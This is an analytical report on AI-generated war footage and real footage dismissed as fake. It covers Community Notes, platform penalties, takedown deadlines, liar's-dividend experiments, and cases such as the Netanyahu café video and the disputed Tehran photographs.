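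Effects were larger when the note writer said the media had been altered, which suggests that notes may work well against deepfakes. But this is only an association, and the data come from 2023, when convincing AI video was rare. Other research is inconsistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later one by the same team that found no effect on engagement. Both could be right if notes reduce sharing once people can see them but usually appear after most of the sharing is over.

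To speed up Community Notes, X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, although human volunteers still decide which ones appear. X's own team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that the daily number of visible notes rose by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, the company's main AI writer produced 52% of visible notes. On posts where it and somebody else both proposed notes, its note came first 60% of the time.

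The AI writers still have to wait for people to become suspicious. X sends them posts after users request a note or show doubt in other ways, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. The median post was about three hours old when it arrived in the fastest feed and ten hours old in the most selective one. If views have a half-life of six hours, only 70% and 31% of them, respectively, would still be to come. Those shares would shrink further while the note was written and rated by the roughly ten volunteers it needs. A tenth of the posts in the fastest feed arrived within nine minutes.

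More notes will not help if they are wrong about the footage. The main AI note writer uses versions of Grok, which repeatedly mistook AI war videos for real ones. To check any claim that footage is out of context, the note writer's software looks for an exact match in the cited source. That should work well for recycled footage but not for a newly generated scene, which has no original to match.

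War also strains volunteers more than paid staff, because a company can move its staff to wherever they are needed. Brookings found more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI in the early weeks of the Iran war, while the share of all notes that volunteers rated helpful had been falling. In February 2026, X introduced a new kind of note, which Grok drafts and volunteers revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) still describes speed and coverage as persistent problems.

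### Reducing distribution and removing accounts

A platform can also show a suspicious post to fewer people while someone checks it. With a half-life of six hours, a post gets about 21% of its eventual views between the third hour and the sixth. If the platform cuts distribution by 80% during those hours while it checks the post, that falls to about 4%. Truong and colleagues recommend reduced distribution for posts that are not obviously illegal, because a platform can reverse it if the post turns out to be real. The 80% is an invented figure, and platforms seldom announce when they reduce a post's distribution, so outsiders cannot easily test how well it works.

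Removing an account can take down many fakes at once and prevent its owner from posting more there. This would probably have helped after the Capitol attack, when every post that Facebook took more than 30 hours to remove came from a page that had already had posts removed. Acting against those pages earlier might have prevented far more engagement than the late removals did. But an owner with several accounts can keep posting from the others, and removing an account by mistake blocks everything else it posts.

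### X stops paying for unlabelled war videos

On 3 March 2026, X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. A second offence would make the suspension permanent. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes this as the platform's first rule requiring any AI disclosure. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out that the rule did not stop anyone from sharing the videos.

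Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), an AFP report from mid-March, quotes Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue saying that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. A premium account's AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel had drawn more views than X's announcement of the crackdown. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, personally asked another premium account to label an AI video of the Burj Khalifa in flames. The account ignored him, and the post stayed up, passing 2 million views. AFP asked X how many accounts it had stopped paying but got no answer.

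The rule may have prevented some fakes, but there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Many people who post AI war videos do not belong to the scheme, researchers told AFP in a longer version of the story, Citizen Digital's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. Those who do belong can reasonably risk being caught. If hiding the use of AI earns a creator ten extra days' income, a 90-day suspension outweighs the gain only if the chance of getting caught is above one in nine. To catch them, X relies on metadata, which creators can remove, and on visible Community Notes, which are rare.

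Nobody seems to have published a later evaluation of the rule, and the scheme it belonged to no longer exists. Pavithran, in *New rules revealed*, reports that X closed the scheme to new members in August 2026 and stopped counting earnings on 7 September. X said some creators had been reusing other people's material to get paid. The replacement rewards original content, but it is unclear whether it keeps the penalty for war videos. If X judges originality by looking for copies, the new scheme may discourage recycled footage more than AI fakes, because a newly generated video is not a copy.

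### Legal deadlines and real footage

Germany and Austria used to give platforms 24 hours to take down plainly illegal posts and a week for less obvious cases. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down, partly because platforms would have had to act before a judge could rule. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to act "expeditiously". Truong and colleagues point out that the act sets no fixed deadline, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe the EU's deadline as 24 hours. India's rules of February 2026 are much stricter, giving platforms three hours to take down illegal content.

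A three-hour deadline would prevent 71% of views in the six-hour example only if it started when the user posted the fake. But Truong and colleagues explain that such deadlines start only when someone notifies the platform. Platforms already report that they usually act within a day of a notice, so much of the total delay probably comes before the notice.

In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, it took a median of 11.3 hours for somebody to write the first note on an AI video. If a formal notice took as long, a 24-hour deadline would prevent about 2% of views and a three-hour deadline 19%. If people reported the fake within two hours, the three-hour deadline would prevent 56%. Faster reporting would therefore prevent more additional views than shortening the deadline from 24 hours to three.

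Many war fakes are also legal, so these deadlines do not cover them. Platforms' own rules may allow them as well. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) says the company removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. Meta left the Haifa clip up on that basis.

The main objection to short deadlines is that platforms will remove real footage. Checking whether a video shows a particular street can take longer than three hours. If a platform can be fined for leaving a fake up but not for deleting a real video, it has reason to delete when in doubt. Automated removal would make this worse, because even a good detector can flag more real clips than fakes when fakes are rare.

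Some evidence suggests that platforms remove a lot of legal material, but it does not show that deadlines are the cause. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 study of comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform. But some users had probably deleted their own comments, and platforms can remove legal comments that break their rules. The legal share was about 95% even in Sweden, which none of the three national laws covered. It is harder to establish how much real war footage platforms delete by mistake, because outsiders can no longer see it.

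A successful appeal may not undo the harm of a wrongful removal. If a platform removes a real video after three hours and restores it after 24, the video loses about 64% of its audience in the model. Attention might recover after the video returns, but people may have moved on to other news. Reducing distribution during a check does less harm, since some people can still see the footage and the witness keeps the post.

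### Which actions depend on recognising the fake

| Action | What the platform must recognise first | Effect on the current post |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | That the post is fake and breaks a rule or law | Ends views of that copy |
| Label or Community Note | That the post is fake or misleading | Reduces sharing more than views |
| Payment penalty | That AI made the video and the creator did not say so | None |
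| Blocking copies | That the first copy is fake | Stops later uploads that match |
| Account removal | That the account posts fakes, or that it misrepresents who runs it | Removes all its posts |
| Slowing every fast-spreading post | Nothing about the content | Leaves more time for a check |

Most of these actions therefore depend on a detector, a provenance mark or an observant person, and more realistic fakes will delay them unless provenance marks identify the fakes that detectors and people miss. Account removal is a partial exception. Meta took down the page behind the Haifa clip for offences it could have found without judging whether the video was fake.

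A platform can slow every fast-spreading post without identifying which ones are fake. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that researchers investigate this approach because platforms struggle to remove posts quickly enough. If a platform doubled a fake's half-life from six hours to 12, removal after 12 hours would prevent 50% of its views instead of 25%. But the platform would also slow real footage of an attack, which people nearby might need to see quickly.

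## When do people take real footage for fake?

Platforms can remove real footage by mistake, and viewers can also reject it themselves. Sometimes a public figure claims that AI made a recording he knows is real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit he gets from this the "liar's dividend". At other times viewers decide on their own that real footage is fake. Mohamed calls such footage a "perceived deepfake".

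When someone calls real wartime footage fake, it can be hard to tell whether they are lying or mistaken. Chopra quotes a post in which Donald Trump said that the buildings and ships people saw on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the pictures. He was right about the aircraft carriers, but Iran had struck the American base in Bahrain. Whether his post was an example of the liar's dividend, in which a liar benefits by dismissing real evidence as fake, depends on whether he knew about the strike.

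### Does the lie pay?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference that viewers make. In a simple version, π is the probability that a viewer gives to a damaging recording being fake before the politician responds. An innocent politician always calls it fake, and a guilty one does so with probability g. Then:

P(fake | denial) = π / (π + (1 − π)g)

Suppose every politician shown in a fake recording denies that it is real, and so do half of those shown in a real one. A viewer who thinks 5% of such recordings are fake should give a denial about a 10% chance of being true. For a viewer who thinks 30% are fake, the chance is about 46%. Liars therefore benefit when people believe fakes are common, even if they are rare. But the excuse becomes less convincing as more guilty politicians use it. If all of them did, the second viewer should go back to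 30%.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals, in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent or gave one of two invented replies. One reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

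When people had only read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who gave either reply. Opposition also fell among people from the other party.

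Results were different for video, which two of the experiments included. In three of the four video comparisons, the lie brought no significant gain in support. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, so growing awareness might explain the change. But the later experiment also used a different survey company and took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high. The politician's reply also depended on the medium. After a video he claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, while after a text he only had to call the story false, which is easier to believe.

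The lie may not need AI. In the remaining experiment, which used only text, claiming that a story was misinformation earned politicians more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which they have always been able to make. Schiff and colleagues add that plain denials may work better now that people expect false stories, but their data cannot test this.

They also found that fact-checks may help. When a fact-check contradicted the politician's claim, the gain disappeared, though it had been only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment. People trusted the media no less when the politician lied than when the politician stayed silent.

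A newer experiment seems to contradict the reassuring result for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 participants in a German study, most of them students, a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants also read an allegation that the politician was drunk, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and rated the video as more likely to be manipulated, by 0.9 points.

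But the study compared lying with apologising, which meant confessing. It estimated that only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through greater suspicion of the video. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing. The experiment had no group that saw the politician stay silent, so it can't show whether lying helped or apologising hurt, and it doesn't overturn the earlier result. It does suggest that people trust video less than they used to. Even after the apology, viewers of one of the two videos were on average undecided about whether it was genuine, although being asked may have made them suspicious.

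### The Netanyahu videos

In March 2026 social media users mistook a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for an AI fake. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) traces the rumour of his death to claims on 9 March that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. Two days later Netanyahu missed a meeting of his military cabinet. He gave a press conference on 12 March, and users shared a still from the video in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers. They concluded that the video was AI-made and that Netanyahu was dead. One such post drew nearly 5 million views.

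The hand was normal. PolitiFact (2026) explained that the light had probably made part of his palm look like a finger. Counting fingers was also an outdated test for fakes.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumour and held up both hands. Doubters said that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. According to an X post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* (2026), a detection app rated the video 96.9% AI-generated. Another post that day, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026), gave a figure of 78.9% for his new video.

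Other tools gave different results. GetReal Security, co-founded by Hany Farid, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. Researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but established that the date on the screen was in 2026. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three expert teams working through Witness found no significant evidence of manipulation. Some of their tools had flagged the area around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the contrast between the cup and the prime minister's jacket.

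Detectors often err on compressed video, and a determined doubter can keep trying them until one gives the desired answer. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real videos, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a given real video about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A single high score is therefore weak evidence of fakery when viewers don't know how many low scores the poster left out.

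The best evidence that the video was real came from other images of the café rather than from detectors. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the video with footage of the café from September 2025. But Grok's replies to users labelled the video a deepfake, and some Community Notes repeated the doubters' claims. Netanyahu posted an outdoor video on 16 March, in which a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, probably because of compression. When he appeared with the American ambassador the next day, some users thought his ears were the wrong shape.

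Zelensky ended a rumour in 2022 by appearing on camera, but Netanyahu couldn't, partly because their videos had to prove different things. Zelensky was unlikely to deny a genuine order, but anyone who thought Israel was hiding Netanyahu's death would expect it to release a fake video of him, so they had almost no reason to be persuaded by one. The café's pictures and the ambassador were better evidence because a deception would have needed their help, though a committed doubter could still believe they had given it.

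Nobody measured how many people believed the rumour. Tuquero cites a count of 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but people also used those words to mock or refute the claim. Chowdhury's conclusion that people online had already made up their minds goes further than this evidence. But the doubt can matter even if only a minority shares it. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

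### False forensic images

People who doubted the café video used a real tool, but in other cases people posted images that only looked like forensic evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026), by anlen and Alimardani of Witness, gives the fullest account.

On 1 March, Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-linked Iranian news agency. The *Telegraph* and the *Guardian* published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmaps" of them, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said AI had very likely made them all. A forensic heatmap uses colour to mark irregular-looking parts of a picture. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed these heatmaps, said they showed no meaningful flaw and that AI-image detectors usually judge a picture as a whole. İlke Demir,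 who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated, partly because their colour key made no sense.

Kouchari posted his original and edited versions side by side and wrote that he did not expect even the raw files to convince his accusers. He later deleted the post. Better evidence already existed, because a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene from another position seconds after Kouchari did.

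Some suspicion of these photographs was reasonable. They reached foreign newspapers through Abaca, the French agency that also passed on SalamPix's fakes, and Kouchari's employer was close to a government that was posting its own fakes. Iran had also shut down almost all internet access when the war began. Tehran residents could hardly post their own footage as they had in June 2025, which made the real pictures harder to defend.

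The second case involved a more trusted source, *The New York Times*, which on 9 March published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said that the picture showed signs of manipulation, in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views. Its evidence included an error level analysis, which checks an image for parts that respond differently to compression. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post that included the app's buttons. A screenshot has its own compression marks, so the result could not show whether the original photograph had been manipulated.

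The account also posted a colourful "normal map", which 3D artists use to simulate how light falls on a surface. Normal maps can't detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay".

TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that conservative commentators repeated the accusation, and that some said the picture dated from 2020. The newspaper replied that the photograph was genuine, that the analysis relied on a reposted copy, and that it does not use AI to make or alter pictures of real events. According to anlen and Alimardani, who give no figures, many Iranians abroad had by then accepted the accusation. Opponents of the government were probably readier to believe it because they did not want to see a large crowd cheering the new leader.

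### What Sudanese commenters went by

Mohamed's study of Sudan is the closest look at why people reject a recording. It compares the most-liked comments under two posts on X. In one, from March 2024, the presenter Jonny Gould shared the cloned recording of General al-Burhan as if it were real. In the other, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said his enemies had used AI to make a leaked recording that was in fact authentic. In that recording, he and two other men gave embarrassing opinions on Sudan's 2018 revolution and on well-known politicians.

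| | Gould's post | Ardol's post |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A fake recording is real | A real recording is fake |
| Comments coded | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Reasons that concerned the source | 37% | 16.4% |
| Reasons that concerned AI | 10.3% | 35.2% |

The last two rows are shares of all the reasons Mohamed identified in distrustful comments, and one comment could contain up to three. The 10.3% includes every comment that called the al-Burhan recording fabricated, even one that just said it was obviously fake, so the share that cited a technical flaw was probably smaller. Commenters more often attacked Gould as an outsider or a paid propagandist. Another 19.2% of the reasons disputed facts, such as his description of al-Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood, and 15.1% expressed support for al-Burhan or his army. Some commenters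 who believed the fake was real defended what al-Burhan seemed to say in it.

Ardol's critics talked about AI much more. They argued that it could not have produced the inside jokes, the local slang or the voices talking over each other. This was sensible in 2023, but the argument gets weaker as voice generators improve. Others told him to stand by his words, and a few said he was not important enough to fake.

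Most commenters were right both times, but this is not good evidence of skill, because someone who rejected every post by a person they disliked would have been right too. A better test would be a trusted person sharing a fake, or a distrusted person telling the truth. Mohamed selected one genuine and one fake post by the same man, Salah Manaa, but reports no results for that comparison.

Sudan's largest case of mistaken suspicion grew out of a rumour with no single author. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti, the commander of the rival paramilitary force, was dead. They explained away new footage of him as AI, a twin or a humanoid robot, and some prominent politicians backed the story. In a later Beam Reports survey, 52.6% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death believed it was real, while the rest distrusted it or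 were unsure. Mohamed thinks many people wanted the story to be true because they felt he deserved to die or hoped his death would end the war. Ardol used the rumour in his own defence, remarking that AI could now imitate the voices of the dead.

The survey asked people what they believed, but the rest of the study relies on comments, which people can post to insult an opponent or show loyalty rather than to say what they believe. The most-liked comments come from whichever side had more people in the thread, and X's recommendations affect who sees a post. Mohamed also had to interpret each comment. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of Sudanese opinion.

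Even so, the reasons suggest that audiences judge a recording more by who shared it and whose side it helps than by technical signs. A fake can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. If a respected Sudanese journalist had posted the al-Burhan recording with a neutral caption, it might have fooled many of the people who rejected it when it came from Gould. The Zelensky surrender video may also have failed partly because it came through hackers and pro-Kremlin channels to Ukrainians who were determined to fight on. Such failures offer little protection, because judging recordings this way also leads people to reject real ones from the side they oppose.

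### Realism or talk?

People were already calling real footage fake when deepfakes were crude, so better fakes alone don't explain this doubt. In the 2022 tweets that Twomey and colleagues studied, false accusations of fakery far outnumbered correct ones, and Mohamed found widespread suspicion in Sudan even though AI fakes were rare there. Experiments also show that warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt a real video. So talk about deepfakes can cause doubt on its own, especially among people who already want to reject what they see.

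It is less certain whether people have become more suspicious overall. Kim and Kim cite research from 2021 and 2022 in which people tended to answer "real" when unsure. In *Synthetic Realities*, a more recent test, viewers called 36% of the real clips AI and about 43% of the AI clips real. Sarfraz and colleagues see a general bias towards answering "AI" in these results, but the mistakes do not lean towards "AI". Half the clips were AI, and viewers gave that answer slightly less than half the time.

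People may also describe themselves as more suspicious than they are. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* asked two groups what they would choose if they could not decide about an image. In the first group 70% said AI-generated, and in the second 89% did. Yet the first group had recognised only 58% of the AI images in the test, and the second only 40%. They presumably never doubted most of the AI images they missed.

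Talk about AI fakes has increased, judging by the rising share of Community Notes that mention AI in the Brookings analysis. But the fakes also became more common and more realistic over the same period, so the notes are not enough to separate the causes of the increase.

Realism probably matters more once a doubt exists. Ardol's critics could argue that AI was not good enough to have made the recording, but someone defending a real recording today can seldom say that. Careful viewers need other evidence, such as a second photographer or a matching café interior, which takes time to find. Nobody seems to have tested the two causes against each other. An experiment could show different groups crude fakes, realistic fakes or only news reports about fakes, then ask everyone about the same real video.
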